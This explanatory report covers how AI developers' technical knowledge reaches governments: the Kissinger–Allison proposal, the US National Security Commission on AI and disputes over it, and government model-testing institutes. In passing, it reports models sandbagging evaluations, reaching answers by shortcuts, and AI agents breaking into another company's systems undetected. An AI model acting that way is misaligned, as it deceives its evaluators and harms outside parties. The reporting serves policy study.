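# Channels between AI researchers and national commissions for technical advice

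## The proposal to connect AI developers with national commissions

Governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence, or negotiate limits on it with one another, need technical advice about what the technology can do, how to measure it and what is likely to come next. Most of the people who could give such advice about the newest systems work for frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. When their knowledge reaches officials, it does so through channels, which are regular routes from researchers to officials, each with its own rules on membership, secrecy and publication.

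Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard professor of government and former Pentagon official, proposed one such channel in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, an essay published in *Foreign Affairs* on 13 October 2023. They call on the United States and China to work together to restrain the most dangerous uses of AI, with nuclear arms control as the precedent. In a single sentence near the end, they ask for a dialogue between the scientists who develop large AI models and the members of national commissions.

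Kissinger had earlier doubted that rivals would share much about AI. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019), he told an audience at MIT that in AI "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons". The 2023 essay does not address that doubt.

### From a commission at home to an international agency

As a first step, Kissinger and Allison propose that every company with the computing capacity to train new models set up a group to study the human and geopolitical consequences of its work.

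The essay's next step is a national commission, a temporary body that a legislature or government sets up to study a question and recommend action, without the power to make rules. The president and Congress would fill it with nonpartisan former leaders from business, Congress, the military and the intelligence agencies. It would propose mandatory safeguards, including continuous assessment of the computing capacity needed to train models such as GPT-4 and stress tests for extreme risks before a company releases a new model. The essay cites as a precedent the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which released its recommendations in 2021. The proposed list of members includes no working AI researchers, so the commission would have to get its technical knowledge from outside.

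Internationally, the proposal begins with a private meeting between President Biden and President Xi, in which each would explain how he judged the risks and what his country was doing about them. To inform their next round of talks, they would create an advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists and others who had thought about the consequences of AI. The group is modeled on Track II diplomacy, in which private experts from different countries hold unofficial talks and report informally to their governments. Track I diplomacy consists of official talks between government representatives. The essay does not address the awkwardness of having two presidents create a group whose members have no formal endorsement from either government. Scientists in that position can speak more freely than diplomats, but nobody has to act on their advice.

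The dialogue between model developers and commission members would run alongside these national efforts. Formal negotiations would follow, at first among the countries with advanced AI programmes, and would aim to create an international framework and an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The commission members who hear the scientists have no power to negotiate, and Kissinger and Allison do not explain how the scientists' advice would reach the negotiators.

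Three years later Congress had still not set up the commission. In October 2026 Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, proposed one again in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026), with a first report due in six months. Its members would include AI developers, committee leaders from Congress, former officials, public-interest representatives and independent experts. Membership would let developers advise the commission more directly, but it would also let their companies help write the recommendations. Congress was meanwhile discussing a different body, a select committee made up of legislators. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* described one such plan, from Senator John Hickenlooper, in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described the matter as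 unsettled on 1 December, with some incoming House committee leaders reportedly lobbying against a select panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

### Three differences from nuclear weapons

Kissinger and Allison give three reasons against copying the nuclear precedent in full, and each one changes what a government can expect from its advisers.

Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies develop AI. Allison (2024), in *The National Insecurity of AI*, points out that governments therefore employed the people who knew most about nuclear weapons, while those who know most about AI are private citizens employed by companies. The companies decide which models to train, which risks to accept and what to make public. A president in the 1950s could order a weapons physicist to brief him, but a president today has to ask AI researchers for a briefing or get a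 law passed to require it. Some people alarmed by extreme risks have proposed nationalising the leading firms, which would restore the older arrangement, but Allison dismisses the idea as "sheer fantasy" in the United States today.

AI is also digital, which complicates verification, the process of checking that parties to an agreement comply. Inspectors can count warheads and missiles, and constraints on these weapons emerged where each side could see what the other was doing. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection and exchanges of missile data. Satellites cannot photograph a model's capabilities, so an adviser on AI has to work out what can be checked at all, as well as explain the technology.

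The last difference is speed. Nuclear arms control took decades, and Kissinger and Allison think AI moves too fast for lengthy negotiations. They want restraints in place before states build AI into their security structures, and in 2023 they cited experts who expected machines to begin setting their own objectives within about five years. Advice on that timetable has to be continuous, but they propose a temporary commission, which usually studies a question, reports and dissolves.

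Many people reject the proposal's last step, arms control for AI. Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) opposes the aim outright. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) describes sceptics with a more practical objection, that states will find AI exceptionally hard to control because it is a general-purpose technology from the civilian world with countless non-military uses. In a direct reply to the essay, The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* asks how Washington could persuade Beijing to help stop the spread of dangerous AI while its own export controls target China. Nuclear arms control, the precedent for the proposal, has also weakened. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* notes that the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019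 and that Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023.

These objections apply more strongly to the treaty than to the exchange of knowledge. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) do not want an arms-control deal, but they do want technical experts beside senior officials in the US–China talks. Technical advice is also needed for confidence-building measures short of a treaty, such as a notification or a hotline, which lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what a state may possess. For example, the two nuclear powers described to each other how they kept their arsenals out of the hands of rogue actors, without giving up any warheads.

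### What developers know and officials do not

Anyone in government can use a released model and read the paper that comes with it, but much of what matters happens before release. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months in internal use and safety testing before the public sees them. Test results can also come out after the model does. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about the model's safety tests.

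*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared four enacted or proposed sets of rules in the United States and the European Union and concluded that regulators cannot reliably determine which systems companies use internally, what those systems can do or how staff use them. At nuclear plants, by contrast, the US regulator keeps inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. AI companies also often use "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, which comply with any request. An official who tests the public version may therefore be testing a more restrained system than the one staff use.

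Training methods and costs are another area of private knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers from February 2026, developers have information that outsiders lack, including the data they trained on, the safety problems that arose in development and the results of internal evaluations. Research shows that filtering training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats, so a government would want to know whether a company had filtered its data. Outsiders cannot simply repeat the work, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027.

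Developers may also be unaware of incidents involving their own systems. In September 2026, ten members of the House of Representatives wrote to its leaders about an attack in which hundreds of OpenAI's test agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The lawmakers pointed out that OpenAI did not notice for a week, according to ExecutiveGov's summary of the letter, *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. A channel that carried only what the company already knew could not have alerted a commission to the attack during that week.

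The last type of information to share is expectations for the next model. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) argues for sharing these early, mainly so that others can prepare. Outside testers can get ready if they know when training will end, and a government can plan its cybersecurity and police responses. A government that first hears of a model from a corporate blog post has to catch up and may overreact.

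Much of this can be done in writing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) lists questions for developers about their internal models, all of which a commission could send in a letter. They include whether the model belongs to the same family as a public one, how it scores on tests of AI research skill, what share of the company's internal computing goes to it, whether it runs without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

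The meaning of the answers is harder to write down. Test scores mislead in known ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that reach right answers by shortcuts, and models that have performed worse in evaluations than in other settings, a pattern called sandbagging. People learn by working with many models to judge whether a jump in a score reflects a real gain, or whether a training method can still yield much improvement. Philosophers and sociologists call this tacit knowledge, know-how that people can use but cannot fully state. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) sets out Collins and Thorne's argument that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using knowledge formed in conversations within small, closed groups of experts. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) adds, from economics, that nobody can verify expertise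 that is hard to state precisely.

Neither work deals with advice to governments, but it seems fairly clear from them that a commission can demand a figure from a company and, given access, check it, while to get a judgement it has to invite a practitioner. The best way to check that judgement is probably to ask another practitioner who works somewhere else.

A commission would need more than documents. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), which deals with legal disputes, lists seven advantages AI companies have over anyone requesting evidence from them: the model, the data, the documentation, the usage logs, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. A commission that obtained the first four would still need the other three to make sense of them.

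### Why the advice may fail

The adviser's employer has a stake in what the adviser says. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to point out that AI firms often control how evidence of risk is produced and shared, and may have reasons to conceal or distort it. Kissinger and Allison were more hopeful. They thought the major companies recognised duties to the country and to humanity, but expected competing firms to underweight the national interest. Baird observes that industries do not typically lobby for their own regulation, and concludes from the companies' recent warnings that the debate over whether government needs to act should be over. But a company can also gain from a warning if the resulting rules burden its rivals more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026)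 proposes giving outside auditors secure access to non-public information so that companies stop "grading their own homework", a remedy that does not depend on the companies' motives.

Secrecy by both companies and governments is the next obstacle. Some commercial secrets are reasonable, since competitors who see a company's figures for computing use can learn of a new training run well before release. Charnock and colleagues propose summaries for the public and details for regulators or for third parties under non-disclosure agreements. The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* describes a White House framework whose details would be shared only with participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. Officials and companies may well talk more candidly this way, but independent scientists cannot correct mistakes in a document they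 have never seen.

The facts also go out of date within months. The best systems improve from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of rules that apply only above a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers then found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, which a training threshold does not count. The advice on the threshold may have been right when it was given. Charnock and colleagues suggest fresh test scores with every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. On that schedule, a commission's first figures would be replaced at least once before it published, even if it reported in six months, as Baird proposes.

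### Five questions for any channel

Kissinger and Allison did not specify the working rules of their dialogue. Five questions address those rules, and they apply to both the nuclear test-ban talks of the 1950s and the AI talks of 2026.

1. Who chooses the experts? A company will tend to send people it trusts, and a government may pick those who already agree with it.
2. What may they disclose? Employment contracts, trade secrets and classification all set limits, and an adviser who knows the answer may have to keep silent.
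3. To whom do they answer? This may be an employer, a minister, a scientific academy or nobody in particular, and it decides who can punish them for unwelcome advice.
4. What can the recipient do with the advice? Some bodies can only publish a report. Others can demand more data, or delay the release of a model.
5. Does the advice reach a negotiator? Excellent advice to a domestic commission may never get to the people who sit across the table from another government.

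## The US National Security Commission on AI, 2018–2021

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Kissinger and Allison cite as a precedent, differed from the commission they propose because its members included people who ran AI research or sold AI services. Congress created it through the annual defence policy act, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. According to the American Institute of Physics, the key lawmaker behind it was Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who then chaired a House subcommittee on emerging military threats.

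The act required the commission to consider how to advance AI development to meet American security and defence needs. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit that campaigns for privacy, later obtained the commission's organisational papers, which list the ten subjects in its mandate (EPIC 2020). American competitiveness comes first and ways to keep a technological advantage second. The risks of military AI, including escalation and the law of armed conflict, come sixth, and ethics seventh. Before anyone had chosen a commissioner, Congress had already asked for much of the enthusiasm for AI that critics later blamed on the commission's membership.

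*Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes how the commission's 15 members were appointed. The secretary of defense chose two, the secretary of commerce chose one, and the chairs and senior minority members of six congressional committees chose the other 12. For example, Frank Pallone, who chaired the House commerce committee, picked Mignon Clyburn, a former telecommunications regulator, according to Multichannel News' *Mignon Clyburn Named to Artificial Intelligence Commission*. Members served for the life of the commission, so officials could not replace an adviser they found inconvenient by waiting for a term to expire.

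The scheme gave both parties a stake in the result, but it left the commission in an odd constitutional position. The act placed it in the executive branch. In *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, Trump (2018) welcomed the commission but objected that a body with twelve members chosen by legislators could not belong to that branch, and said he would treat it as separate. The distinction became important when someone asked which transparency laws applied to the commission.

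Congress gave the commission $10 million from the Pentagon's budget and asked for three public reports, with a classified annex if necessary. C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019) expressed some doubt that this would be enough, and predicted from the list of members that the conclusions would suit the technology sector and the intelligence services. The first two reports came late. EPIC obtained an email about extending the mandate that the chairman sent on 22 April 2019, six weeks after the first meeting. Congress later moved the final deadline from October 2020 to March 2021.

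### Seats for the technology industry

Five commissioners came from four large technology companies. The chairman, Eric Schmidt, had been chief executive of Google and was a technical adviser to Alphabet, its parent company. Andrew Moore headed AI at Google's cloud business. Andy Jassy ran Amazon Web Services, the largest seller of cloud computing. Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, and Eric Horvitz directed Microsoft's research laboratories.

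These five brought different kinds of knowledge. Horvitz and Moore were distinguished AI researchers. Schmidt had a doctorate in computer science and decades in management. Catz had come to Oracle from investment banking, and Jassy had built a business. Catz and Jassy could tell the commission what large customers bought and what large-scale computing cost, which was useful but different from knowing how AI systems work. The commission also had AI researchers from outside the large technology companies. Steve Chien led an AI group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Kenneth Ford ran a nonprofit research institute in Florida, and William Mark led computing research at the institute SRI International.

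All four companies wanted government business. In October 2019, while the commission was sitting, Microsoft won a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon challenged the award in court, and Oracle was already suing over the terms of the competition. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. In December 2022, the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle shares in a replacement contract worth up to $9 billion.

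The commission had no say over contracts, and this history does not show that any commissioner steered one. The overlap of interests lay in the commission's broader recommendations, which were to double federal spending on non-defence AI research, use AI more widely across the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and create a national pool of computing power for academics. A company that sells computing power gains from each of these, whichever company wins a particular contract.

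### How technical knowledge reached the commission

The commissioners all had other jobs. The full commission met every other month and its working groups met monthly, so much of the detailed work must have fallen to the staff. The commission's *Staff List* names 29 people in research and analysis, among them an Army lieutenant colonel, a Navy captain and an Air Force colonel. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari thanks the government departments that lent civilian and military personnel. People from those departments know how a department buys equipment or promotes staff, which AI researchers generally don't, and advice that ignores those procedures tends not to be adopted.

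Almost 60 outside contributors also appear on the list, including Paul Scharre, who writes on autonomous weapons, and Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese AI. The staff could therefore get an independent opinion on a commissioner's claims, at least on some subjects.

Much of the commission's other advice came from briefings. It had received more than 100 by September 2019, some of them classified, and Bajraktari says it consulted hundreds of people from companies, universities, civil society and government. He reports that nearly all of them agreed that the technology was powerful, that more investment in it was urgent and that democratic principles should be followed. Their agreement about investment would be stronger evidence if fewer of them had been potential recipients. EPIC complained that the commission had only selectively published the names of the organisations it consulted, which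 made it hard for outsiders to judge this.

The commission could not compel companies to disclose information. The judge in EPIC's lawsuit noted that nothing in the statute or the court record suggested it could issue subpoenas. It depended on what companies volunteered and on what the commissioners from those companies felt free to say. This mattered less in 2019, when companies published more of their research, than it would today for a commission that wanted to know about unreleased models.

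Arms control was a small part of the plan. The draft for the working groups places treaties and arms control under "Ensuring International Competitiveness", beside export controls, immigration and "potential carrots and sticks".

The commission consulted the public last, inviting written comments in May 2020, more than a year after its first meeting, and closing the invitation on 30 September.

### The lawsuit over meetings and records

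For its first year the commission held every meeting in private and published no agendas or minutes. Lawfare quotes one commentator's complaint that companies and citizens could learn only that its members had met. EPIC requested records from the Pentagon in February 2019 and from the commission in September, and sued when neither produced them.

Two laws were at issue. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request documents that a federal agency already holds. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 demands more, requiring bodies that advise the executive branch to announce their meetings in advance, open them to the public, and make their papers available without waiting for a request. Congress passed the 1972 act because advisory bodies had multiplied and the public knew little about what they did.

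The government argued that the commission was not an "agency" and so owed EPIC no documents. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected this argument in December 2019. Congress had called the commission an establishment in the executive branch, which nearly word for word matches what the Freedom of Information Act covers. In the same defence act, Congress had created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission and expressly exempted it from the information law, so it knew how to write an exemption but had not written one for the AI commission.

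The government then argued that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee. McFadden rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), relying on a change that Congress made in 1974. Before then, a body counted as an agency only if it had substantial authority of its own, and older rulings treated such a body as the opposite of an advisory one. In 1974 Congress widened the definition of an agency for the information law alone. The commission was an agency under the wider definition, but it could make no binding decisions, so it could also be an advisory committee.

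As a fallback, the government argued that the commission fell under an exception for committees made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. McFadden found that the commissioners were neither permanent nor part-time in the legal sense, because they worked at irregular intervals for a temporary body and had jobs elsewhere. He also cited an appeals court's warning that agencies could easily avoid the law if they only had to put private citizens on the payroll for a few days. On 1 June 2020 he ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and publish its records.

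The first public meeting followed on 20 July, by live stream. According to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020), the commissioners unanimously approved every recommendation before them. This suggests that they had settled their differences beforehand. Federal regulations allow them to do so, since members of an advisory committee may still meet privately to gather information and draft papers. The law also keeps the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, including the one for classified material.

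The public could see the commission's decisions and thousands of pages of its records, but much less of the argument behind them. It is uncertain whether this access changed the commission's advice. EPIC reported in May 2020 that the first working-group records it obtained mentioned the privacy risks of AI only once. The final report, which the commissioners approved at an open meeting on 1 March 2021, proposed risk assessments for government AI systems, an independent auditor, more power for the federal privacy board and a task force to consider legal restrictions. Outside pressure may well have contributed to this large shift. But the commission had already published privacy recommendations on contact tracing in May 2020, before the court opened the commission's meetings. It also declined EPIC's main request, for binding limits on how government may use AI.

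The case formally ended in July 2021, when the two sides settled over legal fees. In Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021), EPIC calls the case a great success. But the order came two years into the three-year commission, after the interim report and the first set of quarterly recommendations. A temporary commission can finish much of its work before a court rules on whether it should have worked in public.

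### Autonomous weapons and talks with rivals

The final report devotes a chapter to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The commissioners judged that such weapons can comply with the law of war if their makers design and test them properly and a human commander or operator authorises their use. Some governments were then seeking a global ban in UN talks. The commissioners opposed a ban because countries had not agreed on a definition of the weapons, compliance would be hard to verify, and they did not expect Russia or China to keep any promise to comply.

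The commissioners did recommend talking to Russia and China. They said the United States should state publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and ask both countries to say the same. It should add AI to its existing dialogue with Russia on strategic security and create a similar one with China, to discuss how AI might make a crisis harder to control. They also wanted the government to fund research into technical ways to stop autonomous weapons from spreading. These are mostly confidence-building measures, and they depend less on verification than a ban would.

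Outsiders had requested much of this, as a comment from three organisations concerned with extreme risks shows. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Future of Life Institute and Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence submitted *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) to the commission on the last day for submissions. They accepted that the United States should try to keep its lead, but warned that pursuing it carelessly could cause arms races, accidents and "flash wars", in which automated systems escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene.

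Their requests were fairly specific. They wanted:

- regular dialogues on AI safety with rivals as well as allies, both official and semi-official;
- more emergency lines between senior officials, and human oversight of any AI with control over nuclear weapons;
- an executive order on autonomous weapons, with a State Department study of possible international rules, including a ban;
- tests of military systems that take account of unlikely but catastrophic failures, with periodic review by outside auditors;
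- more federal money for research on AI safety and ethics.

The groups also objected to a sentence in the commission's 2019 interim report that warned against letting "technical hurdles" become excuses for inaction. They replied that the Pentagon should shorten its testing only in rare and specific circumstances. They asked the commissioners to publish any disagreement about autonomous weapons that they could not resolve.

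The final report made recommendations similar to several of these requests. The commissioners called for dialogue with Russia and China, human control over nuclear launch decisions, an independent auditor of government AI, and more research into secure and robust systems. They also reached a common position on a ban, which they opposed before the State Department had done the study that the groups wanted.

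Not all of the overlap came from the comment. In places the groups were endorsing ideas from the commission's own earlier papers, such as an expert body to brief security agencies on AI ethics. The groups also asked for new staff on the National Security Council to coordinate AI policy across government. The commission's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) proposed a White House technology council for a similar purpose, but it appeared in October, too soon after the comment to have been influenced much by it. The commission also had its own source of concern about extreme risks in Jason Matheny, a commissioner who had worked on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

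The timing was also unfavourable to the groups. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Written Testimony*, told a House subcommittee on 17 September that the commission had already made more than 80 recommendations. The October report contained another 66. Most of the commission's programme was in print by the time anyone could have read the comment carefully.

### What became law

The commissioners published recommendations every quarter during 2020, rather than waiting until the end of their work, so that legislators could use them in that year's defence bill. They had agreed this with the armed services committees of both houses. They also drafted legislation themselves. The October report has an appendix with about twenty pages of legislative language that congressional aides could copy, followed by a chart of the funding required.

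The legislators they addressed were also unusually friendly. Stefanik was by then the senior Republican on the subcommittee that heard their testimony, and the witnesses thanked her and the subcommittee's chairman for advancing their proposals.

Congress passed the defence act for 2021 over Trump's veto on 1 January 2021. The act moved the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center up to report to the secretary or deputy secretary of defense, as the commission had asked. It also authorised the secretary to create a senior steering committee on emerging technology, but did not require it. And it began work on the commission's favourite project, the National AI Research Resource, which would give academics access to the computing power and data that companies mostly hold. The provision, which appears in the U.S. Code as *National AI Research Resource Task Force*, did not create the resource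 but set up a task force of twelve people to study whether it was feasible and draw up a plan.

The commission worked well as a channel to Congress, but its advice on rivals was harder to carry out. Although Congress can reorganise the Pentagon, it can't open a dialogue with Beijing, and the commission had no formal link to the diplomats who could. The proposal to discuss AI with Russia relied on an existing dialogue, which Washington suspended after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

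### The conflict-of-interest dispute

In October 2022, CNBC reported that Schmidt had invested in AI companies while he chaired the commission. Slashdot's *Google's Eric Schmidt Helped Write AI Laws Without Disclosing Investments* quotes the main findings. Five months after his appointment, he invested in Beacon, a start-up that used AI in software for freight shippers, and he later made a handful of other direct investments in AI start-ups while chairman. CNBC found no indication that he had broken any ethics rule or law.

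Critics thought this reflected badly on the rules. Newsio (2022), which reprinted the CNBC report, quotes Walter Shaub, a former director of the federal ethics office, who objected to "helping yourself to AI investments" while steering government policy on AI. Schmidt could at least have disclosed his investments publicly. EPIC found that the financial disclosure form he filed with the government ran to 38 pages, far longer than those of his fellow commissioners, but officials withheld the entire form from EPIC.

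Other complaints concerned Schmidt's wider position. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, reported that he had pursued personal and business ties with China's AI industry while warning policymakers about it. He travelled to China two weeks after the commission published its interim report in November 2019. When the commission closed, Schmidt, his vice-chairman Robert Work and Bajraktari set up a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with money from a Schmidt family fund. Advisers may keep arguing for a commission's ideas after they leave, but Schmidt could also fund that advocacy. EPIC notes that the project later published a blog post dismissing protective regulation of AI as "virtue signaling".

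Schmidt's spokesperson answered that Schmidt had followed every rule. The broader defence of the commission is that Congress wanted an outside body with industry members because practitioners had knowledge of the field that officials lacked. The commissioners' testimony supports this premise. They described private advances in AI as breathtaking and said that the government needs industry's help both to use the technology and to reduce its risks.

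The law allows for this defence. Federal criminal law bars government employees, even temporary ones, from working on a "particular matter" in which they have a financial interest. An agency may waive the ban for a member of an advisory committee if it decides that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. Often no waiver is necessary, because ethics regulations do not count broad policy that affects a large and varied group as a particular matter. A commissioner with shares in AI start-ups probably could not advise on a contract for one of them, but could vote to increase federal spending on AI in general.

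Enforcement is also scattered. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the secretary of defense about Schmidt's conflicts of interest on the commission and on a Pentagon advisory board he had also chaired (Office of Senator Warren, 2022). She pointed out that officials must review committee members' interests and check that they comply with ethics law. But Craig Holman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, told CNBC that each agency picks its own ethics officer and that no single person is in charge. According to Newsio, the House passed a bill in 2010 to bar people with conflicts of interest from such commissions, but it died in the Senate.

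The defence seems sound to me for some of what happened but weak for the rest, and the report has to treat the two separately.

A commission that wanted the expertise of people like Horvitz and Moore had to accept their ties to their employers. Private investments are different, because Schmidt did not need a stake in a freight start-up to understand machine learning. He could have stopped investing for three years, or published a list of his holdings, without depriving the commission of anything he knew. The new congressional commission that Baird proposed in 2026 would also seat AI developers, so it would face the same choice.

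### Two other designs

The State Department has a standing advisory body on arms control, disarmament and nonproliferation, the International Security Advisory Board. In October 2023, the month in which Kissinger and Allison published their essay, the board completed a report on what AI means for arms control and verification. It too comes under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, but it usually closes its meetings because members discuss classified material, so the public sees little of how they reach their conclusions. The board's great advantage is that it reports to the department that conducts arms-control negotiations, so its advice reaches negotiators much more directly than the commission's did.

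By contrast, the European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel to help the European Commission supervise general-purpose AI models. Every expert on the panel must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or models, so someone in Horvitz's position could not join. Members must also declare their interests publicly.

Unlike the American commission, the panel can send the European Commission a formal alert if its experts suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model. The experts can also ask the Commission to request information they need for their work. These powers make up for excluding the people who know the models best, but only if the experts can tell from outside which questions to ask.

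## Government institutes that test AI models

A government can hire its own researchers to find out what AI models can do instead of asking the developers. The United States and the United Kingdom each have a standing institute for this. Both do pre-deployment testing, in which a government or outside body tests a model before its developer releases it. An institute can produce its own figures if the developer lets the institute's staff use the model.

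### Two institutes that rely on agreements

The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the branch of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration founded CAISI as the AI Safety Institute. Under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, it reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025).

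On 5 May 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it renegotiated its earlier ones to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models not yet released. Specialists from other parts of government can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which matters because a test for weapons knowledge may reveal what the government knows.

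CAISI cannot order a company to hand over a model. President Trump kept the arrangements voluntary in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gives officials 60 days to design a framework under which developers could offer the government certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. It states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises mandatory licensing.

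The order gives CAISI a small role. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. The Commerce Department advises on the framework's design, but the order does not list the department among those the director must consult when choosing the models.

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statutory power to demand a model, and tests models by agreement with their developers. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, from November 2026, puts the budget of the institute's American counterpart at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget.

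### How the UK institute tested Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. At first it gave the model only to selected partners, because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Most governments therefore had to judge Anthropic's claims without using the model, but according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, Anthropic had given the UK institute early access.

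The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden "flag". On the harder challenges, staff averaged five runs, each limited to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

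The institute has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023, so it could compare the new model with models from Anthropic's competitors. A company can publish such a comparison itself, but readers have to wonder whether it chose tests that favored its own model.

Each challenge tests a single skill, whereas a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many machines. To test this, the institute builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each. It completed the attack in three, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

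A second range, "Cooling Tower", deals with operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it because it got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so the result is weak evidence about whether it can attack industrial systems.

The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether the model could break into well-defended ones. The institute's test ranges had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real networks often have, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. Staff had also told it to attack and given it network access.

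Ten attempts is also a small sample. By a standard statistical calculation, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The token limit may have lowered the success rate, because the model was still improving as it approached 100 million tokens and the institute expected it to do better with more.

The institute's post gives the scores, a comparison with other models and the limits of the tests, but it does not explain what its staff told Anthropic before publication or what they sent to ministers. It also advises organisations to install security updates, restrict access and keep comprehensive logs, and refers them to the National Cyber Security Centre. A minister could act on that advice without understanding the tests, but could not learn from the post whether a well-defended bank was safe.

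These figures were soon out of date. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The first success on Cooling Tower is harder to dismiss, and it shows that the April failure was a poor guide to what a newer version could do about a month later.

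### What testers cannot learn alone

An institute that tests a model only after it goes on sale gives its advice too late to affect the release. It needs the developer's consent to test the model earlier.

The institute also needs the developer's consent to test a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, and NIST reports that developers frequently give it. Testers who have only the protected version can find out how well the safeguards work, but cannot easily find out what an attacker would gain by bypassing them or stealing the model.

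In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An official with access only to Fable would mostly have seen it refuse to help with cyberattacks.

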